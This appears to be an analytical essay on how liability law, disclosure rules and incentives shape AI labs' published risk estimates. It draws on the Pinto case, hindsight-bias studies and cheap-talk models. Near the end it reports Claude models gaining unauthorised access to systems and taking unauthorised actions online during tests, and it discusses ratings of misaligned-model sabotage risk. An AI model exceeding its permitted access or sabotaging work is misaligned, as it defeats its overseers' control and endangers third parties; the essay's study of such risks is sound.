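Ordinary damages compensate the victim, while punitive damages punish the defendant and deter others. Weil notes that punitive damages require malice or recklessness under current US law. In 1979 the California Supreme Court held that driving drunk could count as malice if the circumstances showed a "conscious disregard of the probable dangerous consequences."

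To get punitive damages from a company in California, a plaintiff generally also has to show that an officer, director or managing agent took part in the conduct or approved it. The hospitals may therefore win only compensation if just two other testers saw the tester's message. They have a much better case for punitive damages if the chief executive read it and released the model without asking for another test.

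Using a risk estimate to prove conscious disregard is a problem because any company that honestly estimates a risk then knows about it. In the 1990s a Georgia jury awarded $101 million in punitive damages against General Motors over a pickup truck whose fuel tank had caught fire, though an appeals court later overturned the verdict. A witness had presented the company's own analysis of fuel fires, and Viscusi reports that the jurors a journalist interviewed kept saying "they knew."

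But knowing about a risk differs from disregarding it. The lab that estimated 0.05% considered the precaution and rejected it for a reason that the Hand formula supports. If the lab wasn't even negligent under that formula, it makes little sense to punish it for doing the calculation.

### The Ford Pinto memo

The most famous risk estimate in American product law concerns the Ford Pinto, a cheap small car of the 1970s, and much of the popular story about it is wrong.

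In 1972 a Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway and burst into flames when another car hit it from behind. The driver, Lilly Gray, died, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, suffered severe burns. The California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981) records that, after a six-month trial, the jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million.

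The popular version of the Pinto story comes largely from Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977), which blamed an internal cost-benefit analysis for Ford's eight-year delay in making cheap improvements. A companion piece, Mother Jones' *11 vs burn death* (1977), printed the figures from a memo in which Ford estimated that an $11 change to each of 12.5 million vehicles would cost $137 million and prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burn injuries and 2,100 vehicle fires. Ford valued preventing these at $49.5 million in total, including $200,000 per death.

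The law professor Gary Schwartz corrected this account in a 1991 article, *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*, which Overlawyered's *Posts Tagged ‘Ford’* summarises. The memo covered American cars in general. It dealt with fires after rollovers, while Grimshaw's car had been hit from behind, and it didn't weigh the cost of a repair against the cost of lawsuits. Ford had prepared it in response to a proposed federal safety rule, and the regulator had used the $200,000 figure itself.

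The memo's numbers should have raised doubts about the popular version. They cover 12.5 million vehicles, while *Pinto Madness* put the number of Pintos on the road at a little over two million.

Viscusi writes that the plaintiffs nevertheless used the memo in court to portray Ford as callous. But the appeal court had much more direct evidence for upholding the punitive award. Before production, Ford had crashed a Pinto into a barrier at 21 miles per hour. CaseBriefsCo's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* reports that the impact tore the fuel neck from the tank, which was also punctured by a bolt head.

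The jury also saw a different staff document, a 1971 report recommending that Ford managers save $20.9 million by waiting until 1976 to add a protective cover or liner to the fuel tanks. The appeal court held that the jury could reasonably infer that management knew of a fix costing $4 to $8 per car and put it off to save money. According to the Center for Auto Safety's *Attachments B*, the jury chose $125 million because that was slightly more than Ford's profit on the Pinto.

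The Pinto's safety record was closer to average than its reputation suggested. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) uses Schwartz's figures, which show 7.0 fatal accidents involving fire a year for every million Pintos, compared with 7.3 for small cars generally. For deaths in rear-end crashes with fire, the Pinto was about 22% above comparable cars, though Schwartz warned against reading much into that comparison. Even an average record wouldn't have fully answered the plaintiffs, who argued that Ford knew about a cheap fix and decided to wait.

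### Judging a precaution after the disaster

A jury has to judge a company's precaution by what the company could have known beforehand. Kamin and Rachlinski tested whether people can do this. They randomly assigned 76 Stanford undergraduates to one of three versions of a story about a city deciding whether to keep a drawbridge operator on duty through the winter. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and could prevent a flood that would cause $1 million in damage. On these figures, the city should hire the operator only if the annual chance of a flood is above 10%.

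Each student listened to about 30 minutes of testimony, with slides. In the foresight version, a planning committee was deciding whether to have the operator. In the hindsight version, the city had decided against the operator, a barge and ice had lodged under the bridge, and the owner of a flooded bakery was suing. The witnesses gave nearly identical evidence in both versions, including 60 years of river levels. The third version was the same trial, except that the judge warned the students about hindsight and instructed them to think of other ways events could have turned out.

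In the foresight group, 6 of the 25 students (24%) would have hired the operator, but in the ordinary trial, 15 of 26 (58%) found the city liable for not doing so. The judge's warning made almost no difference, since 14 of 25 (56%) still found the city liable.

The experiment used students who decided alone, while real jurors deliberate together. It also left out the instruction that the plaintiff has the burden of proof, which might have made the gap larger than it would be in a real trial. But the students in the trial groups also gave higher estimates of the chance of a flood, which suggests they weren't acting only out of sympathy for the bakery.

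Some of that increase may be sensible, because an event that happens was probably more likely than the lowest estimates suggested. But a juror can update her beliefs correctly and still apply the wrong legal test.

A juror considering the $4 million precaution might start out thinking that 0.1% and 0.05% are equally likely to be the true probability of a disaster. Her average is 0.075%, so she would expect the precaution to save $3.75 million, which is less than it costs. Then she learns that the disaster happened. Since it was twice as likely to happen if the true figure was 0.1%, she should now think 0.1% is twice as likely to be right as 0.05%. Her average rises to about 0.083%, and the expected saving rises to about $4.2 million. Her reasoning is correct, but if she uses the new number to judge the lab, she will hold it liable for a decision that looked right when the lab made it.

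Having a judge rather than a jury decide the case may help a little. Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* found that state judges made fewer errors than jury-eligible citizens, whose errors were particularly large for unlikely events with very large losses, such as an AI catastrophe. But Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises a 2016 study that found hindsight bias in judges' assessments of negligence too.

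### Do jurors punish the analysis itself?

In *Corporate risk analysis* (2000), Viscusi tested what happens when a company has written down that it is trading money against lives, which Kamin and Rachlinski's city hadn't done. He gave 489 jury-eligible people versions of a case about a car with a dangerous electrical system. The company didn't make a design change that would have cost $40 million, or $400 per car, and prevented ten expected deaths, at a cost of $4 million per life saved. A court had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation, and the participants had to decide whether to add punitive damages.

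In one version the company did no cost-benefit analysis. In another it valued each life at $800,000, the amount of the court award. In a third it used $3 million, the federal car safety regulator's value at the time. Both analyses found that the cost exceeded the benefit, because each life would have cost $4 million to save.

Viscusi then ran a follow-up study with 206 people. In one version, a staff engineer had done an analysis that did not affect the decision. In the other, the company explained that similar analyses had led to stronger doors and other improvements, and that it had chosen design changes that might save more lives at less cost.

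| What the company did | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Valued a life at $800,000 | about the same | $3.5 million |
| Valued a life at $3 million | no lower | $10 million |
| Follow-up: ignored an engineer's analysis | 89% | $3 million |
| Follow-up: explained how its analyses had improved safety | 76% | $1 million |

The median award against the company that followed the regulator's practice was ten times the median award against the company that did no analysis. Viscusi suggests that jurors anchored on the $3 million figure the company had used, then chose a higher one to give the company a stronger reason to care about safety.

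In this study, 85% of participants wanted to punish the company that didn't do a risk analysis, although the result is often taken to mean that a company is safer without one. The analysis mainly changed how much the company paid. Participants read short scenarios and answered a survey, without hearing lawyers argue or deliberating. In *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, Lempert criticized this kind of research more broadly, arguing that a related article by Viscusi and the psychologist Reid Hastie failed to make the case for changing the jury's role in setting punitive damages.

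Viscusi's scenarios also didn't include a company that estimated only the probability of a disaster, as most AI labs do. His companies had put a price on human life, and that may be what offended people. A jury might react less strongly to "0.05%" than to "$3 million per death", though a plaintiff's lawyer could easily ask how many deaths the lab had been willing to risk.

### Can one email make a company careful?

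A written warning can badly damage a company's case in court, so employees might be able to use one to make the company act before anyone gets hurt. Casper (2023) makes this argument in *The 6D effect*, which is named for "Duty to Due Diligence from Discoverable Documentation of Dangers". It's relatively hard to hold a company liable for a risk if nobody can prove that the company knew about it. One email from an employee can supply that proof, which makes it more expensive for the company to ignore the danger. Casper advises people at risky companies to insist on discussing dangers in writing, and says that labs concerned with safety should have explicit policies on documenting these discussions.

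His examples include the Pinto, the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire in London, and lawsuits over PFAS chemicals. By his account, the company ignored the warnings in all three, so they are better evidence that warnings hurt companies in court than that warnings make companies careful.

Some people who replied to the post doubted that the extra caution would be well directed. An engineer who works on trains said that a manufacturer made the horns on new trains louder after someone pointed out in an email that drivers could sound the horn at a volume that broke the rules. The engineer said this saved no lives and annoyed everyone living near the tracks, but the lawyers no longer had to worry about the email. This is only an anecdote, but it is a clearer case of an email changing a company's behaviour than any of Casper's own examples, and the change was for the worse.

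Another commenter asked what an email adds if the employee is willing to testify, since a sensible company would say that it had believed other engineers who disagreed with her, rather than deny that she had warned it. Others answered that without a document, her managers would say they didn't recall the conversation, and she would be one witness against several. Their disagreement suggests that the email matters most when the company would otherwise deny having been warned.

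Several people also said that mistaken warnings are expensive. If ten engineers speculate by email about what might go wrong, a plaintiff can use whichever guess resembles the accident. The company then has to pay lawyers to explain that email, even if it did nothing wrong. Some companies respond by restricting what employees put in writing, which would defeat the purpose of Casper's advice.

### The case for keeping good records

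*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues that thorough safety documentation lowers a careful developer's liability. It cites research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that good records of how an operator manages risk can significantly reduce the operator's liability. The idea is that a company accused of carelessness needs records to show what it did years earlier.

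Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, agree that a company can already cite its use of best practices as evidence of reasonable care. But following industry practice isn't a complete defence. Kierans and colleagues point to a 1932 case in which a court held that a tugboat should have carried a working radio receiver, even though most tugboats didn't, because a receiver cost so little compared with the cargo. If every AI lab skipped a cheap test, a court could still find all of them negligent.

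Having no estimate can also count against a company. The test for negligence covers what a company *should* have known, so a lab that never measured how many attackers get past its safeguards can't defend itself by saying it didn't know. Deliberately avoiding the measurement can be worse. Alexander Law's *Can I Recover Punitive Damages in a Product Liability Case* lists a manufacturer's intentional failure to test a product's safety among the facts that make California courts more likely to award punitive damages.

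Kierans and colleagues rely mainly on comparisons with other industries, where risk records help a company only if it acted on them. Viscusi's results fit this. The company that ignored its engineer's analysis did about as badly as the others, while the one that could point to safety improvements faced the fewest demands for punishment. In the hospital example, the tester's message would damage the lab least if the lab could also show a record of the second test and the changes that followed.

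The lab would still face a difficult choice if the second test confirmed her figure and fixing the safeguards meant delaying the model by six months. If it released the model without the fix, its documentation would prove that it knew the risk, and only a good reason for the release would help it in court.

### Lawsuits against AI companies

Plaintiffs have begun to use AI companies' own safety records in this way. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages to ChatGPT for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that the company never cut off the conversations. It also alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing of its GPT-4o model into one week to launch ahead of Google.

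The parents use the scores to show that OpenAI knew of the risk, and the shortened testing to show that it skipped a precaution. The scores are a kind of risk estimate, but because they concern one user at a particular moment, they are much stronger evidence of knowledge than a general statement that chatbots might harm vulnerable people. OpenAI could answer that a score no employee read doesn't show knowledge. That would be a stronger defense against punitive damages, which depend on what senior people knew, than against negligence, because the parents can reply that somebody should have been reading the scores.

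California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI relies on a count of incidents. OpenAI allegedly disclosed fewer losses of control than it acknowledged. The state can use that gap to argue both that the company could have foreseen the attack on Hugging Face and that it misled the public about the danger.

Both complaints contain allegations, so they show what plaintiffs think is worth presenting, not what a jury will accept. The most damaging records in both concern things that had already happened.

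## Which way do the incentives push the number?

A lab that might be sued is careful about what it writes down, but the other uses of a risk estimate create different incentives. In the hospital example, suppose the lab's safety team now believes that 20% of the criminal groups get past the safeguards, which makes the annual chance of a successful attack about 4%. The lab has promised not to release a model if that chance is above 3%.

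| Use of the estimate | What it rewards | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Release limit | A lower number | A number above 3% delays the product |
| Duty to warn investors | A higher number, or a longer list of risks | Investors can sue over a risk the company left out, but seldom over one it included |
| Possible lawsuit | Vague wording | A plaintiff can compare a figure with the company's own files |
| Duty to disclose what the lab knows | Fewer tests | The lab has nothing to disclose about a risk it never measured |

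Each of these tendencies has exceptions. A possible lawsuit can also push the number down, because under the Hand formula a lower probability makes skipping a precaution look more reasonable. Some people inside the company have reasons to push it up. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, describe an "I-made-the-right-mistake" defence among intelligence analysts, who may inflate the probability of a threat because underestimating an enemy is much worse than overestimating one. A safety researcher who expects executives to release the model if the risk estimate is under 3% could reason the same way.

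Different uses can also require different numbers, even when no one distorts the estimate. Jackson and colleagues say that enforcing a risk threshold may require a cautious upper bound, while a rough or low estimate may be enough to decide which safeguard to improve first. The lab could honestly give 4% as its best guess and 10% as its upper bound, provided every reader sees both. Jackson and colleagues also report a concern that many current methods produce lower bounds, because the modellers cover only some of the ways a disaster could happen. If so, a lab that compares its total with a release limit is using a number that is too low, even if incentives haven't influenced it.

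### A small reward for a low estimate

There are ways to reward people for stating honest probabilities. A common one penalises the estimator by the square of her error. She reports a probability r, and the outcome counts as 1 if the attack happens and 0 if it doesn't. If she believes that the probability is p, her expected penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

Her report affects only the first term on the right, which is smallest when r = p, so she does best by reporting what she believes.

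Now add a cost of c for each unit of risk she reports, perhaps because a higher estimate means more delay and more arguments with her managers. She will choose r to minimise (r − p)² + cr, and the best choice is

r = p − c/2

If p = 4% and c = 0.04, she reports 2%. Reporting 2% instead of 4% raises her expected penalty for inaccuracy by 0.0004 but lowers the other penalty by 0.0008.

The formula subtracts two percentage points from every estimate. The incentive therefore has little effect on the estimate for a common event, where a belief of 50% becomes 48%, but it reduces the estimate for a rare event to zero if the belief was 2% or less.

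She would also be hard to catch. If she gave 2% to each of 100 unrelated events that really had a 4% chance, there would be about a 23% chance that two or fewer happened, which would make her record look fine. A reader who knew c could add the two points back, but outsiders rarely know how much pressure an estimator was under. Even knowing c, a reader couldn't tell a belief of 2% from a belief of 1%, since she would report both as zero.

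If she instead gained 0.04 for each unit of risk she reported, as she might when drafting warnings to investors, she would report 6%. The same person would then want 2% in the release decision and 6% in the prospectus, and a plaintiff could point to the discrepancy. A phrase such as "low but material" fits both documents, so conflicting incentives can lead her to hedge even when either incentive alone would have led her to give a number.

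A lab's situation differs from this example in two important ways. First, a release limit imposes its full penalty as soon as the estimate exceeds it. Suppose the estimator receives a fixed penalty of 0.0009 for reporting a risk above the 3% limit, and nothing else depends on her report apart from the penalty for inaccuracy. If she believes the risk is 5%, she will report 3%, because the inaccuracy penalty is only 0.0004. If she believes it is 7%, reporting 3% would bring an inaccuracy penalty of 0.0016, so she will report 7%. Estimates that fall just inside a limit are therefore the ones to distrust.

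The other difference is that the estimate may never be scored. If the chance that anyone will compare it with what happened is only one in ten, the expected penalty for inaccuracy shrinks to a tenth and the shading grows tenfold. With the original c of 0.04, she would subtract 20 points, and would report zero whenever she believed the risk was 20% or less.

A company can also meet a safety threshold without anyone misstating a belief. Suppose a regulator requires an average score of at least 60 on each of two safety tests. One model scores 90 and 40, another scores 40 and 90, and both fail. If the company sends each user's request to one of the two at random, the combined service averages 65 on both tests and passes, although neither model has improved. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) proves that a rule can deter every failing company and keep every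 passing one only if every random mixture of failing systems also fails. Checklists with several requirements usually violate this condition. The paper's experiments cover fairness and models that rely on misleading patterns, but the same method could work wherever a release rule uses averages on several tests.

### What can a lab say that readers will believe?

In those examples, the estimator could at least be scored. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies what happens when no claim carries a penalty and nobody can check it. A sender knows something that a reader doesn't, and wants the reader, who acts on the sender's message, to act as if the truth were somewhat different. Under standard assumptions, the sender can credibly reveal only which of several ranges the truth falls in. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies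 mistakes in the original proof that such outcomes exist, but confirms the theorem with a correct proof.

In a simple example, a risk index runs from 0 to 1, and every value is equally likely beforehand. The lab wants readers to believe a figure 0.05 below the truth, and readers know this. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the figure readers believe and the figure that side wants them to believe.

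An exact figure can't survive here. If readers took figures at face value, a lab with a true index of 0.60 would report 0.55. Once readers learned to add 0.05, it would report 0.50, and they would have to correct for that too. Broad categories hold up because moving down by a whole category changes the reader's belief by more than the lab wants. With a bias of 0.05, at most three can survive:

| Category | True index | What the reader believes on average |
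|---|---|---|
| "Low" | 0 to 0.53 | 0.27 |
| "Medium" | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.70 |
| "High" | 0.87 to 1 | 0.93 |

A lab whose risk estimate is 0.60 would like readers to believe 0.55. If it says "medium", they will believe 0.70, which is 0.15 too high, but "low" would lead them to believe 0.27, which is 0.28 too low. The lab therefore truthfully says "medium". For a lab at the boundary of 0.53, both words would leave readers equally far from the number it wants them to believe.

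A lab with bias b can use N informative risk categories only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. With b = 0.05, the expression equals 0.6 for three categories and 1.2 for four, so the lab can use at most three. A bias of 0.01 would allow seven, while at 0.25 or above readers should ignore the lab's report. Each category is also wider than the one above it, by 4b. In the three-category case, "Low", the word the lab most wants to use, covers over half the scale and is the least informative about where the risk lies.

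The lab gains nothing from this on average, because readers allow for its bias. Crawford and Sobel show that, under some further assumptions, both the sender and the reader would prefer the finest set of categories that can be sustained, if asked before the sender learns the truth. Three categories is only the maximum, though, and readers might instead ignore the lab altogether, in which case it has no reason to choose its words carefully. Three categories would still remove about four-fifths of the reader's uncertainty, measured by average squared error.

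A real lab differs from this model because readers can check some of what it publishes and the law punishes some false statements. But *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) adds a second kind of message, on which misreporting is penalized, and finds that as the penalty approaches zero, the outcome gets arbitrarily close to the one with no penalty. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million may be small enough for this result to apply to a company with Anthropic's revenue.

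Two other assumptions make the model too optimistic about labs. Real readers don't know the size of the bias, so some will take "low" at face value. The risks that matter are also unlikely to be spread evenly over the scale. If most of them are near the bottom, nearly every AI system will be rated "low", and the rating will no longer distinguish between them.

A lab may want to understate risk to reassure its customers and overstate it to protect itself against legal claims from investors. If both groups read the same statement, these opposite biases could partly cancel, and the lab could credibly give a more precise estimate. This is a reason to give everyone the same estimate, but a lab that can write separate documents for each group loses the benefit.

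Vagueness persists even when sellers can prove their claims. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) consider a seller who doesn't yet know its product's quality and can choose which test to pay for and whether to reveal the result. They conclude that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market. A lab that picks its own tests can often arrange to report that a model "did not reach the threshold", which is a pass/fail result.

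### Choosing not to find out

A lab that will only ever publish the word "low" has little reason to pay to learn that the risk is 4%. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei, 2015) shows that when a sender can always choose a less detailed, cheaper study, she tells the reader everything she learns, because she never pays for detail she would keep back. A lab that publishes a vague estimate may therefore know nothing more precise.

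Labs also have reason to learn the details because their engineers need them. Measuring exactly how attackers get past the safeguards helps engineers repair those safeguards. An exact estimate of what an attack would cost the hospitals is less useful inside the company, so a lab has less reason to pay for it.

A duty to disclose gives firms another reason not to look for risks. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, model firms that can pay to discover how harmful their products are. They compare a rule that makes firms publish what they learn with one that lets them stay silent, in which case customers can't tell whether a silent firm found a problem or never looked. The following invented figures show the effect for a product that is equally likely to be safe or dangerous.

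| Profit, in $ million | Firm must publish | Firm may stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, good result | 12 | 12 |
| Tests, bad result | 2 | 5 |
| Average if it tests | 7 | 8.5 |
| Doesn't test | 6 | 5 |
| What the test is worth to the firm | 1 | 3.5 |

A test that costs $2 million is worth running only if the firm may withhold the result. Being able to hide a bad result raises the profit from testing. It also lowers the profit from not testing, because customers suspect any silent firm of hiding a bad result. When firms must disclose their results, customers know that a silent firm hasn't tested, so they have no reason to hold its silence against it.

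The effect doesn't depend on the price of the test. If a bad result forced the firm to withdraw the product at a loss of $1 million, its average profit with the test would be $5.5 million. That is less than the $6 million it makes by not testing, so it would refuse even a free test. In Matthews and Postlewaite's 1985 model of testing and disclosure, testing costs nothing, according to Polinsky and Shavell. Dranove and Jin, in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, cite Matthews and Postlewaite for the finding that mandatory disclosure may lead sellers to collect less information. They give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to publish every study.

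In theory, sellers would disclose their products' quality without a law requiring it if they all knew that quality and could prove it at no cost. The best seller would disclose to stand out, the second best would then have the same reason to disclose, and so on down to the worst. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, some firms stay silent because they can pass as firms that never tested. Dranove and Jin describe other reasons for silence. For example, cigarette companies are reluctant to disclose the long-term harm of smoking, even if their own brand is less harmful than others, because the disclosure could reduce demand for all cigarettes. An AI lab with better safeguards than its rivals might keep its risk estimate to itself for the same reason.

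Polinsky and Shavell find that requiring firms to disclose their test results can be better for society, but so can letting them withhold bad ones. In their model, the advantage of allowing silence is that firms run more tests and the public hears more good news, which leads people to buy safe products they would otherwise have avoided. With catastrophic risk, the public mostly needs the bad news, so a rule that leads to more tests but lets labs hide the alarming results is much less attractive.

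Mandatory disclosure also needn't reduce testing. The government can require testing as well as disclosure, and Polinsky and Shavell agree that if it could mandate testing perfectly, it should mandate disclosure too. In practice, testing rules have gaps. US bicycle makers have to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one. SB 53 leaves a larger gap, because it requires a lab to follow its own framework but lets the lab decide which tests to promise in it.

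Mandatory disclosure discourages testing less when the firm can fix what it finds. When Polinsky and Shavell add negligence to their model, they assume that a firm chooses its level of care before it learns how harmful its product is, so it can't respond to a bad result by making the product safer. If the firm in the table could turn a bad result into a good one for $3 million, the test would be worth $4.5 million even with mandatory disclosure. The duty to disclose will therefore discourage a lab more from looking for flaws that would delay the model by six months than from looking for flaws it can patch in a week.

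Liability can change the answer too. Under *strict liability*, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Because the firm will compensate them, customers don't need to worry about a bad result, and the two disclosure rules lead to the same amount of testing. Under negligence the original problem remains, because firms in the model take enough care to avoid having to pay. The strict liability result assumes that the firm can afford the damages and that the victims are its customers. But a lab may be unable to pay the claims from a catastrophe, and the hospitals in the ransomware example aren't its customers.

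### When people believe the low number

In these models, everyone knows what they believe and chooses what to say. But at a real lab, many of the people who publish a low estimate will sincerely believe it. *Motivated reasoning* means accepting a welcome conclusion on weaker evidence than an unwelcome one. Someone who reasons this way can arrive at an estimate of 2% without ever having privately believed it was 4%.

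A lab's risk estimate can end up too low through steps that all look responsible. Suppose that 20% of attackers get past the safeguards, and that the lab's test is noisy, showing 10% half of the time and 30% the other half. When the test shows 10%, the team accepts it. When it shows 30%, somebody reasonably asks whether a setting was wrong, so the team runs the test again and uses the second result. The final figure will average 15%, or 17.5% if the team averages the two runs instead of using only the second. Nobody has lied, and the records show that the team double-checked an alarming result, which is what a court would want to see. To avoid the bias, the team has to decide how many runs to do before it sees the first result.

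Sincerity makes an estimate easier to defend but no more accurate. An estimator who has talked herself into 2% meets the sincerity requirement in both SB 53's exception and *Omnicare*, though she still has to show that her belief was reasonable. Discovery won't turn up a memo in which she gave a different number. But the executive deciding on release is worse off than if she had knowingly reported a number she didn't believe, because then he could have asked her privately for her actual estimate.

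*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews the many psychological studies of when making people answer for their judgements reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement. For accountability to help, people must expect, before they decide, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience they respect and whose views they don't know. They must also feel no pressure to justify what they said earlier.

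If the launch date is already set, a lab's safety team knows what its executives hope to hear. If the last report called the risk "very low", a team that gives a higher estimate has to explain what changed. People who know what their audience wants tend to adopt the acceptable view because it saves effort, while those who don't know have to anticipate objections from every side. So it should help to have the team write its estimate before anyone sets a launch date, for a reviewer who hasn't given an opinion.

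Accountability can also change which mistakes people make without reducing their number. Tetlock and Mellers illustrate this with three equally skilled analysts who judge whether countries are secretly building nuclear weapons. One accepts many false alarms to avoid a single miss, another does the reverse, and the third weighs both errors equally. Punishing misses will make all three raise more alarms, but it won't help them tell which countries are building weapons. A law that punishes companies for failing to warn may likewise produce more warnings without making them better informed.

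In experiments, *process accountability*, in which people answer for how they reached a judgement, tends to work better than *outcome accountability*, in which they answer for whether it was right. In one study, process accountability led to better-calibrated probabilities. This seems encouraging for AI labs, because negligence depends mainly on whether a company acted reasonably. But Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) note in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* that participants in most of these experiments didn't know which procedures their evaluators preferred, so they had to think broadly. Employees usually do know, and may follow the accepted procedure even when it is a bad one. Staff at a lab preparing for a lawsuit or an audit may do the same, because they have a good idea of which procedures will be checked.

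The little evidence here from working professionals supports this worry. In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) ran a simulated meeting with staff from several advertising agencies. Accountability could lead them to emphasise what the people they answered to would find acceptable rather than the most accurate information. An advertising meeting is very different from a safety assessment, but it resembles one more than most of the laboratory studies do.

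### What pushes back

Reputation is the simplest way to counter this pressure. If the estimator in the scoring example cared ten times as much about her record for accuracy, she would shade her estimate by 0.2 percentage points instead of two, and report 3.8%. But her record can only have this effect if it covers events that people can check, such as when a model reaches a certain capability or how many attackers get past new safeguards.

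People can game such a record too. Tetlock and Mellers recall that Heinz paid managers bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year. The managers delivered steady growth by shifting shipment dates and prepaying for services, at a cost to the company. A forecaster can improve her average score by answering more easy questions, or by insisting that a failed prediction was right except for the timing. An outsider can prevent most of this by choosing the questions and setting the deadlines in advance.

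A lab can also counter these incentives by consulting staff who disagree. Lu (2017) extends Crawford and Sobel's model to several senders and finds that consulting senders with small, opposite biases is useful, although even together they can't reveal everything. A lab might ask for separate estimates from a product manager who leans slightly low and a safety researcher who leans slightly high, and publish both. If the two agree on 4%, readers can trust that figure more than they could trust either estimate alone.

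However, the researcher has to be willing to disagree. Tetlock and Mellers suggest that formal rewards for accuracy can protect dissenters, because someone who suffers for an unpopular view now can expect to be rewarded if she turns out to be right. This works poorly for a risk of 4% a year, since she would probably wait many years for an attack to prove her right. It could work for her claim that 20% of attackers get past the safeguards, because the company can test that next month.

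Finally, a lab that believes 4% and publishes 2% has to worry that someone will later find the 4% in its files. It can remove the mismatch by publishing 4% or by making sure nobody writes 4% down. Staff can easily keep an overall estimate of catastrophe out of their email, but they can't so easily avoid recording test results, which engineers need to repair the safeguards. Fear of discovery should therefore do more to keep a lab honest about how often attackers got through than about how likely it thinks a disaster is.

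## What have AI labs said about the risk of their models?

Between October 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of *misalignment*, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, at least six times. The first four ratings were "very low" and the last two were "low". OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly publish capability estimates, so Anthropic's reports are the best place to see how a lab rates the risk itself.

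### Anthropic's ratings in February and August 2026

Anthropic's February Risk Report was the first under its new policy and covered four threats. By August, three of the ratings had gone up.

| Threat | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned models sabotage important work | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| AI automates research, and technology advances dangerously fast | Very low | Low |
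| Models help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible | Low but not negligible |
| Models help someone make a new kind of chemical or biological weapon | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, in a summary rating for both kinds of weapon |

Anthropic's misalignment risk rating had barely changed before August 2026. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model, as very low but higher than for previous models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5 (a document labs publish with each new model) at first rated the risk "low" in the summary and "very low" in the section it summarised. Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary to "very low" on June 25. Seven weeks later, the August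 report raised the rating to "low".

In between, Anthropic had disclosed that Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests, because a third party's test environment was set up incorrectly. The UK AI Security Institute then reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had deliberately run the models without their usual cyber safeguards.

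Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 says the company raised the rating because it had become less certain, even though it thought its arguments probably still supported a lower one. These positions can be consistent, because doubt about an argument can raise the overall risk estimate even if the argument is probably sound. Suppose the risk is 0.1% if Anthropic's argument is sound and 5% if it isn't. If the company is 99% sure of the argument, its overall estimate is about 0.15%. If the incidents reduce its confidence to 90%, the estimate rises to about 0.6%, although the risk is still most likely 0.1%. But readers can't tell whether "low" is Anthropic's overall estimate or a cautious upper bound.

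The biological rating rose because Anthropic found a gap in its safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the bioweapon filters did not run on the company's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the models there and produced roughly 133 million exchanges.

Anthropic later searched these exchanges and marked 1,197 conversations as high risk. All but 62 came from its own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, so the gap probably did little harm.

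It did much more damage to the argument for "very low". In February Anthropic had listed the people it allowed to use Claude without the filters, including up to 10,000 at a life sciences company, a few hundred others, and US government users with security clearances. It hadn't considered the 50,000 contractors. The company now rates the February risk as "low" and says that finding this gap makes it more likely that others exist. Ord and colleagues' warning about flawed arguments applies here, because Anthropic could have been right about every route it examined and still have underestimated the risk.

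Anthropic's most concrete tests for automated research no longer registered improvements in its models. Anthropic also saw early signs that AI was speeding up work at the company. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, had already found that the February report did not adequately support its "very low" risk estimate.

### Do the words stand for numbers?

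*Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews Anthropic's August report section by section. Mowshowitz doubts that "very low", "low" and "medium" have strict definitions. He calls the conclusion on misalignment "kind of vibey" and would lean towards "medium". Without definitions, readers can't tell whether he and Anthropic disagree about the level of risk or only about what to call it.

Anthropic gives numbers for some parts of its arguments. In February it said it was prioritising kinds of sabotage that could make a global catastrophe much more likely, for example by increasing its probability by half or more. This figure measures the severity of the sabotage but not its likelihood.

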